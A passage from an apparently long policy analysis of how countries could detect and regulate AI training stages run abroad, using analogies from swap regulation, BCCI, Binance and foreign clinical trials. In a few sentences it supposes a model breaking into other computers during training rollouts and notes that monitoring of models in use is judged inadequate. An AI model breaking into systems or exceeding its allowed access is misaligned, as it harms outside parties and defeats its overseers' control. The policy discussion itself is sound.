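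In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps trading, explained how it would use this power. Many of its rules would apply to a foreign affiliate if an American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps, that is, promised to pay if the affiliate could not.

Large American banks responded by removing the parent company's guarantees from many swaps between their London affiliates and other non-American parties. This took the swaps outside the American trading requirement without changing the affiliate or its parent, but the other party lost its legal claim on the parent. Critics doubted that a parent would let its affiliate fail. In December 2007, Citigroup had taken $49 billion of assets onto its own books to rescue investment funds that it had no legal duty to support.

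The CFTC tried several responses. In November 2013, its staff said that American rules applied to a trade if people in the United States regularly arranged such trades, even if a London affiliate signed the contract. Banks objected, and the agency repeatedly postponed the policy before dropping it in 2020.

Another test was harder to avoid. In 2016 the CFTC adopted collateral rules for swaps that covered registered foreign dealers if an American parent had to include their results in its consolidated accounts. It no longer mattered whether the parent guaranteed the swaps. A bank can easily delete a guarantee, but it generally has to give up control of a subsidiary to stop consolidating it.

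The CFTC's broader cross-border rule of 2020, by contrast, left out most unguaranteed affiliates of American banks, partly because the Federal Reserve already supervises those banking groups as a whole.

A would need a similar test to decide which developers count as its own. The American reporting regulations proposed in 2024 covered companies' foreign branches but perhaps not separate subsidiaries. Basing the reporting duty on consolidated accounts would cover both.

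### Recognising equivalent foreign rules

When countries extend their rules abroad, one transaction can fall under two sets of rules. Financial regulators reduce this overlap by recognising foreign rules that achieve similar results, so a firm needs to follow only one set. The EU calls this equivalence, and the CFTC calls it substituted compliance. Regulators usually also want assurance that their foreign counterparts will enforce the rules and share information.

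In an article for VoxEU, Benos and his co-authors predicted that the geographic split in the swap market would shrink or disappear if Europe adopted similar trading rules. The EU adopted such rules in January 2018. A month earlier, the EU and the CFTC had recognised each other's trading platforms, so banks on both sides could use platforms in either place.

Brexit then showed that activity can move even when two jurisdictions have nearly identical rules. From January 2021 the EU and Britain each required their banks to trade certain swaps on approved platforms, but neither approved the other's platforms. Both approved American ones, so some British and EU banks used those to trade with each other. London's share of euro swap trading fell from nearly 40 percent in July 2020 to little more than 10 percent in January 2021, according to the data company IHS Markit. Platforms in the EU and the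 United States gained share.

Governments can also withhold recognition for unrelated reasons. In 2019 the European Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during negotiations over a wider treaty with Switzerland.

If A and C both required training declarations, recognition could let a developer file one instead of two. It would not help with B, which has no such rule to recognise.

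### The bank that no authority supervised as a whole

Applying a rule to a whole group works only if some authority can see the whole group. The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972, and for most of its existence no authority could see all of it. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* (Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, 1991) reports that the bank eventually operated in 69 countries and had about $20 billion in assets.

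The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg that owned two main banks, one chartered there and the other in the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies, and the Cayman authorities did little to regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI's managers ran the group from London, and until 1987 the group divided its audits between two firms. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on BCCI by US senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, concludes that BCCI deliberately created this structure to avoid regulation.

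The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank that the places that had chartered it were responsible for supervising. In 1985 Luxembourg's regulators suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have let the Bank of England become lead regulator. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

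In December 1985 Bank of England examiners spent a week at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). One of them reported that BCCI's real head office occupied six floors of a building in London, and proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved the managers there elsewhere. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain did not meet as a joint group until May 1988, after BCCI had appointed Price Waterhouse as its single auditor, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

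Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England in early 1990 that it had found heavy losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI open with money from Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family and government became its majority owners. It also let BCCI move its headquarters and records there, which later kept the records from British and American investigators. It tentatively agreed to let BCCI split into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong.

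In June 1991 Price Waterhouse described enormous fraud at BCCI in a special audit, and regulators seized the bank on 5 July. Kerry and Brown give much of the credit to Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, whose criminal investigation was close to an indictment that would have brought the bank down anyway.

BCCI combined arbitrage with concealment. Its charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands were legal, but it also falsified accounts and secretly bought American banks, and its divided structure made both harder to detect.

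Limits on market access gave the United States some protection. American authorities never allowed BCCI's own offices to take deposits from the general public. When BCCI closed, its last two American offices owed outsiders less than $25 million. But BCCI had also bought a Californian bank through a front man, and that bank's failure cost the American deposit insurance fund at least $130 million.

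### Making one authority responsible

The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) responded to such cases by making a home authority responsible for the whole group. (The committee, whose name is now spelled Basel, brings together banking supervisors from major economies.) The home authority must receive consolidated information about the bank's worldwide business and check that the information is reliable. It must also be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision and stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries.

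Before a bank opens an office abroad, both the home and the host authority have to consent. They should also agree that each may collect information from its own banks' offices in the other's country. If the home authority cannot supervise the bank adequately and is not working to improve, the host should keep the bank out or supervise its local offices itself.

The committee cannot make binding law, so the standards depend on this threat of exclusion. If a country supervises its banks badly, those banks may be unable to expand abroad. Congress had already imposed a similar condition in 1991, when it barred foreign banks from opening new offices in the United States unless they were under consolidated supervision at home.

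Critics doubted that this would be enough. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in a George Washington University law journal, argued that the standards were hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation. Kerry and Brown noted that the American law would still admit a bank from a country whose regulator was lax, and that foreign secrecy laws could still hide evidence. The Basle Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations for dealing with problems supervisors had met in applying the standards.

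For AI, the equivalent would be a group-wide training declaration that a developer's parent company would file in A, covering every stage its subsidiaries ran. A could also forbid its developers to train in any country that would not let A's officials check their records, which would parallel the power to stop a bank from opening offices in particular countries.

### Binance and the claim to have no headquarters

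Unlike BCCI, which was based in several countries, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance claimed to have no headquarters. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and soon moved its operations to Japan. In 2018 Binance announced plans to move to Malta, but in 2020 Malta's financial regulator said it had not authorised the company. Zhao said Binance's office was wherever he was. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator said it could not effectively supervise the company, partly because Binance's British affiliate had not answered basic questions.

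American law required Binance to register and to guard against money laundering because it had American customers, so American authorities did not need to settle where it was based. Binance had officially blocked Americans from its main exchange in 2019, but the case was one of concealment rather than arbitrage because the company helped some of its largest American customers hide their location and keep trading.

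In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty, agreeing to pay more than $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors. Zhao resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

The Binance case shows that a company cannot escape a large country's authority merely by refusing to name a headquarters. But Binance had operated for six years before it settled, and it settled because it wanted to stay in business. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, travelled to the United States to plead guilty, leaving the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

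### Which lessons apply to AI training

Finance is a good guide to the corporate side of the problem. A leading developer, like a bank, usually has one parent company that can find out what its subsidiaries do. A developer could also move only its agentic stage, much as dealers moved only their euro trades with one another. And most developers need large markets. Dollar swaps stayed under American rules because dealers needed American trading partners, and a developer that depends on customers in A or C is similarly constrained.

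The comparison is weaker for detection. Benos and colleagues could measure the shift to Europe because a clearing house had recorded each trade and the parties to it. Training runs leave no comparable record with a central institution, and even the cloud company hosting a run may not recognise it as training.

Banking supervisors also started much earlier. In 1975 the Basle Committee first set out how countries should divide responsibility for international banks, yet BCCI still lacked effective supervision of the whole group when it collapsed sixteen years later. Authorities that oversee AI have only a few years' experience and no agreed division of responsibility for a training run that crosses borders.

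Bank fraud also tends to be discovered when the money runs out. Price Waterhouse could find a shortfall in BCCI's accounts because loans had gone unpaid. An undeclared agentic stage creates no such shortfall, even if the resulting model is dangerous. In the worked example, its cost of about $270 million would appear in the developer's accounts as an ordinary payment for computing, and the accounts could be accurate.

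## What clinical trials show about research moved abroad

A drug company can test a medicine on patients in one country and use the results to sell it in another, much as a developer could run agentic training in country B and sell the model in country C. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND), which resembles a training declaration. It describes the trial plan, the staff's qualifications and the protections for participants, and the FDA then has 30 days to object.

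But the duty to file an IND does not apply to trials held entirely abroad. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, explains that federal law bans unapproved drugs from interstate commerce and that an IND is an exemption from that ban. The ban does not extend to foreign countries, so a trial there needs no exemption. *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, published by Applied Clinical Trials, adds that the FDA cannot require companies to file an IND for such a trial. The inspector general had found in 2007 that the agency often learned of a foreign trial only when a company submitted the results.

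### How far trials have moved

The 2010 report covers the drugs and biologics (vaccines and other products made from living things) that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Among the applications with enough information about trial locations, 80 percent contained data from foreign trials, and ten applications relied on foreign data alone.

| Share outside the United States | Drugs | Biologics | Both |
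|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57% | 87% | 78% |
| Trial sites | 55% | 50% | 54% |

The 78 percent foreign share of participants is a little misleading, because a single trial in Sweden enrolled almost 83,000 people. Without that trial, the share would be about 69 percent.

Since then, China has become the main destination. It hosted fewer than 8 percent of the world's trials in 2010 but had overtaken the United States in newly registered trials by 2020, according to research cited in BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. Much of this research is by Chinese companies developing their own drugs, so not all of it moved from the United States. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* cites a study that counted 18,999 drug development programmes worldwide in 2024, up from 10,417 in 2015, with China and the United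 States now sharing the lead in early-stage work.

### Why companies test drugs abroad

Cost and recruitment explain much of why companies run trials abroad. The inspector general notes that trials are cheaper in many countries and that larger populations let companies run bigger trials in less time. Some governments also approve a drug only if the company has tested it locally, which can draw trials to those countries. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise cites speed, cost and access to participants as the reasons companies continue to look abroad.

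Lighter oversight cannot explain most of the move that the inspector general measured, because 60 percent of the foreign sites were in Western Europe, which regulates trials strictly. It is a more plausible motive for moving phase 1 trials, the small first tests of a drug's safety and dosage. In Australia, a company can start most of these once an ethics committee has approved the plan and the company has notified the national regulator, which doesn't review the plan itself. But Australia also refunds smaller companies up to 43.5 percent of their eligible research spending through the tax system. A company that goes there gets both advantages, so its choice is weak evidence of which one mattered.

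The FDA also seems unsure whether companies can cut corners by going abroad. A senior official told BioSpace that the agency wanted to end the "perception or reality" that they can. The consultant Charlie Paterson describes a different regulatory motive in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026). He says that the FDA's loss of experienced staff in 2025 can lead to more cautious advice and more trial holds, which pushes companies towards other regulators. If he is right, these companies are avoiding delay and uncertainty rather than disclosure.

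### How the FDA accepts foreign results

A company that did not file an IND has to supply similar information later. The rule is section 312.120 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which LegalFix's *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND* reproduces. It works in four steps:

1. The company runs the trial according to good clinical practice, a standard for conducting and recording trials. An independent ethics committee has to approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and participants have to give informed consent, except in some life-threatening situations.
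2. When the company applies to start an American trial or sell the drug, it explains how it met the standard. It describes the investigators' qualifications, the facilities, the drug, the protocol and results, the ethics committee's decision, how it obtained consent, what it offered participants and how it monitored the work.
3. The FDA decides whether it needs to inspect the site. If so, it must be able to validate the data there.
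4. If the trial fails either condition, the FDA does not accept it as support for the application. It still examines the data, so it can take account of any dangers that the trial revealed.

The FDA can waive these requirements if that would benefit public health. It adopted their current version in 2008, when it replaced a reference to the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of medical ethics, with one to good clinical practice (Federal Register, 2008).

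The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign data* sets further conditions for an application based only on foreign data. The results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must be of recognised competence. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner had tested only in China, partly because it doubted whether the results applied to Americans. In April 2025 the agency approved another cancer drug, penpulimab, after inspecting investigators in China. Goodwin notes that three of those inspections were for a trial run only in China.

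This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in the Stability AI case it fell on Getty. A drug company that cannot show how it ran a trial cannot use the results. The FDA can also refuse the data if the host country's secrecy laws keep inspectors out.

### Article 25 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation

The European Union has a similar rule for companies that want to run a trial there and rely on earlier trials from other countries. Under Article 25 of the Clinical Trials Regulation, those earlier trials must have followed principles equivalent to the EU's on participants' rights and safety and on the reliability of the data. Otherwise, European authorities must disregard the data when assessing the application. A separate EU law requires companies applying to sell a medicine to state that their foreign trials met European ethical requirements.

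Article 25 also lets a company use data from an earlier trial that began after the Regulation took effect in January 2022 only if the company entered the trial in a recognised public register before it started. A company that might later want to run trials in Europe therefore has to publicly record its work in Australia or China in advance, although European law does not govern the work itself.

Article 25 is a working example of the kind of rule that would let country C admit an AI model only if the developer declared its agentic training beforehand. Neither of Quintais's objections to recital 106 of the AI Act applies to Article 25, because it is binding and regulates what European authorities may consider, not what researchers may do abroad.

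### How often inspectors visit

The power to inspect means less if the regulator seldom uses it. According to the 2010 study, the FDA had inspected investigators at 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7 percent) and 102 of 5,459 American sites (1.9 percent). It had made no inspections in 52 of the 72 countries with trial sites, including Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of participants (13,628).

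These low rates are partly deliberate. FDA reviewers chose sites to inspect that had many participants, unusual results or a large effect on the findings. One visit to a large site can check more data than visits to several small ones. The possibility of a visit may also encourage other sites to keep honest records.

There appears to be no newer official figure for the share of foreign sites that the FDA inspects. The closest data are in slides by Ayalew, an FDA official, in *International Clinical Trials*. They list 6,671 inspections in the United States and 1,825 elsewhere from 2012 to 2022, which makes the foreign share 21 percent, compared with 31 percent in the 2010 study. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of inspection, but there is no sign in them that inspections moved abroad along with the trials.

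The overall number of FDA research inspections has recovered since the pandemic. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 completed inspections of clinical investigators in 2024, up from 437 in 2021 but down from 681 in 2023. It does not separate foreign inspections from domestic ones. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* puts research inspections of all kinds at more than 1,000 in both 2024 and 2025.

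An AI authority would have a much easier task than the FDA in one respect, because it would have far fewer sites to check. The FDA had almost 12,000 sites to choose from for a single year's approvals, while few companies can afford an agentic training stage that needs 67,000 H100 chips. An authority could check the records of every such run if it knew about them all and the host countries let its officials in.

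### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The legal test for foreign data has stayed the same, but governments have changed much of the surrounding rules and guidance. International regulators finished a major revision of the good clinical practice guideline in January 2025, which the EU began applying that July and the FDA published in September. Since the end of January 2025, when a three-year transition ended, every trial still running in the EU has had to follow the Clinical Trials Regulation.

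In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. McGuireWoods' *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities* says the agency had focused most of its foreign inspections on drug factories but had also begun visiting research firms.

The FDA turned to trials in September 2026. In its statement *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), senior officials acknowledged that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without notice. They promised more foreign inspections, including of phase 1 trials, and more openness about sites that deny or restrict access. Applied Clinical Trials quotes their warning that "sponsors and clinical investigators must open their doors to the FDA" before a product can reach the American market. (A sponsor is the company or institution responsible for a trial.)

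Inspectors' access to foreign trial sites can become a diplomatic problem. In November 2026, a US House committee alleged that an investigator at a Beijing military hospital had obstructed FDA inspectors in 2021 and 2024 by requiring them to recognise China's claims over Taiwan, according to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026). The committee recommended banning data from Chinese military hospitals and from Xinjiang, where it has concerns about human rights. The ban is not yet law, but five large American drug companies have already ruled out new trials at such sites, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026).

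The committee's chairman had earlier asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had inspected the site in the previous 12 months. If the inspection rate were close to that in the 2010 study, this rule would exclude nearly all Chinese sites, including well-run ones. A country that accepted agentic training done abroad only from recently inspected sites would also effectively ban most of it, unless it hired enough inspectors.

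The American government is also introducing reforms meant to persuade companies to begin testing drugs in the United States (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). BioSpace says the programme, Operation TrialBlazer, aims to shorten early development by as much as a year. The FDA has launched a pilot in which companies submit parts of an application as they finish them, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*.

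Another proposal would halve the fee for a drug application that includes a phase 1 trial based in the United States. The full fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, so the discount would be worth more than $2 million. A similar sum would hardly influence where a developer runs an agentic training stage that costs $270 million.

### The Trovan trial in Kano

Rules on accepting foreign trial data protect patients in the country where a company sells a drug much more than people in the country where it runs the trial. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, Pfizer tested an antibiotic called Trovan on children at a hospital in Kano. It gave about 100 children Trovan and another 100 ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, and several survivors were left with disabilities such as deafness or paralysis.

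Meningitis often kills or disables children, so these figures do not show that Trovan harmed them. The families accused Pfizer of testing the drug without informed consent and of giving the comparison group too little ceftriaxone. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said that parents had consented orally. But a letter showing approval by the hospital's ethics committee turned out to be backdated, and the hospital had no such committee at the time. A Nigerian government panel concluded in 2001 that Pfizer had conducted an illegal trial of an unregistered drug. The public learned of the panel's report only in 2006, when the Washington Post obtained a copy.

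The FDA never approved Trovan for children. Even rejecting every result from Kano would have come too late to help the families. The families sued, and in 2009 Pfizer agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano's state government that included a fund for victims. The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, fifteen years after the trial.

A federal appeals court allowed Nigerian families to sue Pfizer in the United States under a law that lets foreigners bring claims for violations of international law. The Supreme Court later ruled, in a separate 2013 case, that this law generally does not cover conduct abroad, so victims of a similar clinical trial today would find it much harder to bring such a lawsuit.

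Agentic training could also cause harm before anyone sells the model, for instance if a model with internet access broke into other computers during a rollout. Country C could refuse to admit the model afterwards, but the damage would already have happened, perhaps to people in B. To prevent it, B would need its own rules, or A would have to require its developer to take precautions in B.

### Suspensions over GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

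European regulators have used access to their market to punish unreliable research in India. Generic drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, and their makers must show that the copy enters the bloodstream in the same way as the original. They often hire contractors to test this on a few dozen healthy volunteers.

In 2014 French inspectors visited one such contractor, GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, and found that staff had falsified heart tracings, apparently over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 1,000 versions of medicines that companies had tested there, counting each form and strength separately. About 300 had enough evidence from other sources, but the agency recommended suspending roughly 700 others until their makers supplied new data. The European Commission made the recommendation binding in 2015.

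The agency had no evidence that any of these medicines was harmful or ineffective. The suspension was a response to unreliable evidence, and the burden fell mostly on drug companies that had hired GVK and had not falsified anything themselves, which gives such companies a strong reason to check their contractors. A rule for AI could work the same way, with a developer losing access to the market if a contractor in B falsified training records.

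India protested and postponed trade talks with the EU. In the following years, European regulators took action over data from several more Indian contractors. Spanish inspectors found irregularities at Synapse Labs in Pune, and in 2023 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending most of the roughly 400 generic medicines tested there. It confirmed the recommendation in 2024. The threat of losing the European market evidently did not stop misconduct, although nobody knows how much more there would have been without that threat.

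The regulators also let national authorities delay a suspension for up to two years if patients depended on a medicine and had no good substitute. Country C would face a harder version of this problem if thousands of its businesses had built their software on a model whose training records turned out to be false. A developer with a widely used model might reasonably doubt that C would withdraw it.

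### Registration before the first patient

Medical journals got companies to register their clinical trials publicly, which governments had struggled to do. By the early 2000s, researchers knew that companies often published favourable trials and left others unpublished. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that member journals would publish a trial only if its organisers had entered it in a public register before the first patient joined. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

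The condition applied wherever the trial took place and needed no treaty or extraterritorial law. Researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the largest register, measured its effect. Between May and October 2005, the number of registered trials rose by 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714, and new registrations rose from about 30 a week to about 220.

Part of that jump came from researchers registering older trials before the deadline, and compliance remained incomplete. A 2009 study of 323 published trials in three medical fields found that fewer than half had been adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear statement of the main outcome. More than a quarter were not registered at all, so journals were breaking their own rule by publishing them. Governments later wrote registration into law, including in Article 25.

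Registration resembles a training declaration more closely than an IND does, because it is a short notice that needs no approval. It was also cheap, which probably helped adoption. But registrations are public, and AI developers would object to publishing their agentic tasks and rewards. The journals did not ask companies for trade secrets such as manufacturing methods, and an AI register could likewise list only the developer, the starting checkpoint, the kind of training and its planned size.

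The journals could press drug companies to register trials because the companies want doctors to read about their products in respected publications. The original rule exempted many phase 1 trials, whose organisers often had less interest in publishing. AI developers can announce a model on their own websites, so a journal or conference could not put the same pressure on them. Large business customers or insurers might be able to, by refusing to deal with developers that had not registered their training.

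### A product that works without approval

The biggest difference from AI is that a company can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it, so the regulator can demand answers about trials it had no power to stop. An AI developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends, without showing anyone how it trained the model.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require anything like drug approval, even for a developer that sells its model. If country C required training records before any sale, it would also need a standard to judge them by. Clinical trials have such a standard in good clinical practice, which took decades to develop and is now recognised by regulators in most large markets. Agentic training has nothing comparable. Most countries that host trials also have an ethics committee or regulator watching the work, but country B would have neither, and it doesn't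 require a declaration.

The speed of review would also matter. The FDA generally has ten months to review a standard drug application and six for a priority one. Even six months is as long as Moonshot usually takes between major models. Developers would more easily accept a review like the FDA's 30-day review of an IND, which takes place before the research begins.

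## How a regulator could learn of a training stage run abroad

Country A, where the developer in the worked example has its headquarters, could learn about the agentic stage in country B from the developer, the data centre's operator, B's government or an international body. Each route needs some form of pressure, such as fines, a ban on sales or a refusal to supply chips. The routes differ most in when the information arrives and whether they still work if the developer never sells the model.

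| Remedy | Who reports to whom | When | Coverage of the stage in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | Developer to the country of sale | Before each stage | Yes, if that country has the condition; no, if the developer never sells |
| Parent-company declaration | Parent company to A | Before each stage | Yes, even if the developer never sells |
| Operator reports | Data-centre operator to its own government or to A | At rental and during the run | Partial: the amount of computing, but not the tasks |
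| Chip or host-country conditions | Data centres to B, and B to the chip supplier's government | Before or during the run | Yes, if B depends on that supplier |
| Recognition of equivalent rules | Developer to one authority, which informs the others | Depends on that authority's rules | Only if B has a similar duty |
| Country certification | Developers and data centres to their national regulator | Before each run | Yes, if B joins; otherwise members can refuse the model |
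| Treaty | Governments to an international body | Before each run | Yes, if B joins |

### Harms that come before a sale

A check at the point of sale suits harms that arise when customers use a model. If the regulator in country C learns that a developer rewarded a model for finishing tasks without penalising dangerous shortcuts, it can demand more tests before anyone in C uses the model.

Other harms can occur without a sale. The model could break into a computer system during a rollout, or someone could steal its weights from the cluster in B. The developer might also use the finished model for its own research and give it access to the developer's systems. C's regulator would learn of such a model only after the stage had ended, if at all.

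Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to intervene before training produces a dangerous model. They argue that once one exists, governments must also control its use, which takes more invasive monitoring. Rules on internal use are still a weak substitute. *Beyond Training* says the AI Act's duties for models in internal use are undeveloped in practice. It also rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and finds none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

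Early information prevents harm only if the authority can act on it, for instance by making the developer disconnect the training environments from the internet. A declaration also goes out of date, because engineers adjust the rewards during a run, as Cursor's engineers did. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a workable solution, in which officials approve a set of small changes in advance and the developer reports each one when it makes it.

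### What an inspector could verify

Suppose the developer declares that it used 67,000 H100 chips in B for twelve weeks, performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations and trained the model on a particular set of tasks. The chip count and hours are the easiest to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) explains that cloud companies already record both for billing, and that these records are hard for customers to falsify.

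The bill also sets an upper limit on the operations. Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and by the length of the run in seconds gives

67,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.26 × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10²⁶.

Real runs are much slower. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20 percent of maximum speed, and at those speeds the same bill fits 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would also fit a pretraining run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill is therefore consistent with the declaration, but it would be equally consistent with a declaration of half as many operations.

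Network traffic, power use and counters inside the chips could narrow this range and help to distinguish training from ordinary use. Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy under research conditions, but they warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site with a single electricity meter, where smaller training jobs add signals that resemble those of the main run. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) finds that the electrical trace of a single weight update can remain visible amid inference.

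That trace would not appear in B if the developer produced only rollouts there and updated the weights in A. But cloud companies often meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so the operator might notice new weights arriving after every update.

The tasks and rewards are the hardest part to check. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody can currently verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data. The draft treaty includes re-running declared work as one of its methods, so an inspector with permission to see the code or data could test a sample. The inspector would start from one checkpoint, repeat the update using the saved rollouts and scores, and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint apart from rounding differences.

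A match would be good evidence that those rollouts produced that update, but not that the developer had declared every run. The inspector could look for undeclared runs by comparing the declared computing with all the computing the developer had rented. The inspector would have to rely largely on the developer's word that it had used no undisclosed chips.

### Declarations as a condition of sale

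C could refuse to admit a model unless the developer had declared every training stage before starting it, wherever it ran, and had agreed to inspections. The developer's contract with the data centre in B would have to give C's inspectors access to the records. A could impose the same condition on a model that the developer sold back into A.

A developer that will never sell in C has no reason to file, but one that is undecided does, because an undeclared stage would keep the model out of C permanently. European rules that require drug trials to be registered in advance create the same incentive. Filing would be a small burden on the developer, but C would have to hire inspectors who understand training code, and some developers might choose to keep their models out of C.

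Other governments might retaliate, even if the condition were lawful. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for emissions from flights to and from its airports, including the parts outside European airspace. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the rule, but China told its airlines not to comply without government permission. The US Congress was close to passing a law that would let the government impose a similar ban on American airlines when the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

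A demand for records might meet less resistance than a demand for money, if the regulator's market is valuable enough. For years China did not let American regulators fully inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 the United States passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges unless China allowed full inspections. China gave way, and in December 2022 the American audit regulator reported complete access for the first time. The United States or the EU might have that much influence over AI developers, but few other markets would.

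### Declarations by the parent company

A could instead require the parent company of every developer based there to declare all training the group does worldwide, much as home authorities supervise a banking group as a whole. The parent would report to A before each stage, giving the location, the starting checkpoint, the tasks and the planned amount of computing. The duty would also need to cover training the group commissions from others. Otherwise, the developer could avoid reporting a stage by paying an unaffiliated company in B to run it.

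This remedy covers the worked example and both of its variants, and A can adopt it without any other country's agreement. It does not cover developers based elsewhere. Complying would mostly take staff time, unless A also made the developer wait for approval.

Developers would object that a full description of their tasks and rewards could help a competitor copy their methods. Their own government is probably the least risky recipient. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends that countries with leading developers oversee those companies directly, because an international inspectorate could leak their techniques to rivals. A could also accept a short notice and leave the details at the company's offices for inspectors to read.

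A's officials still could not enter the data centre in B without permission, so a dishonest parent might leave the run out of its declarations. A could catch this by comparing the declarations with the group's payments for computing. It could also learn of the run from employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, and the engineers who direct a run in B may well live in A. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make it riskier to leave a run out.

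### Reports from data-centre operators

The company that operates the data centre can report a run that its customer has not reported. Heim and colleagues want such companies to verify who their large customers are, keep records of the computing used, report suspicious runs and cut off customers that lack a required approval.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, included part of this plan. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposed regulations also covered foreign companies that resold the American companies' services.

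The plan would have missed the agentic stage in B for two reasons. If A were the United States, the developer would not have been a foreign customer. Whatever the developer's nationality, the operator would have seen only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, without knowing that 8 × 10²⁵ had already been used to train the checkpoint.

Heim and colleagues expect developers to find it hard to avoid a threshold by splitting up their training. If the threshold is slightly above the compute of current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers. In the worked example, two providers are enough because the model's training compute is only 40 percent above the threshold. Operators would therefore need a much lower threshold, or a duty to ask whether a job starts from an existing checkpoint and how much compute was used to train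 the checkpoint.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could let its cloud companies report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally. An American operator in country B would then report a developer based in country A to A's government. The United States already claims a similar power over data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets it demand records that American cloud companies store abroad.

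This power would work much better in some host countries than in others. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries where American companies accounted for all the data-centre investment that could be linked to an operator, and eight where Chinese companies did.

Operators fear that customers will switch to competitors that ask fewer questions, and Heim and colleagues accept that a country acting alone could push the riskiest projects towards places with less oversight. A customer planning a run of this size has few alternatives, because not many companies can supply 67,000 chips. The plan is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, since it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes for such cases.

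### Chip exports and agreements with host countries

A country that supplies chips could ask B's government to collect the information. The United States exports nuclear reactors and fuel under cooperation agreements that normally require the buyer to accept international inspections. It could similarly promise B a reliable supply of chips if B required its data centres to report large training runs and passed the reports on. American conditions on chips, including those in the November 2026 rule, do not yet require such reports.

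An agreement of this kind would cover the stage in B whether or not the developer sold the model. The regulator could learn of the stage before training began if B required data centres to report new contracts. B would have to pay for the supervision and might lose customers who value secrecy.

If A is not the United States, it would have to persuade the US government to ask on its behalf. B could also buy Chinese chips instead. Heim and colleagues warn that tying chip exports to oversight could hurt the American chip industry and works only as long as the United States and its partners keep their lead. But an agreement that guarantees supply would give B a reason to keep buying from the United States and its partners. Trager and colleagues point to existing export-control groups whose members agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot go to another.

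### Recognition of equivalent rules

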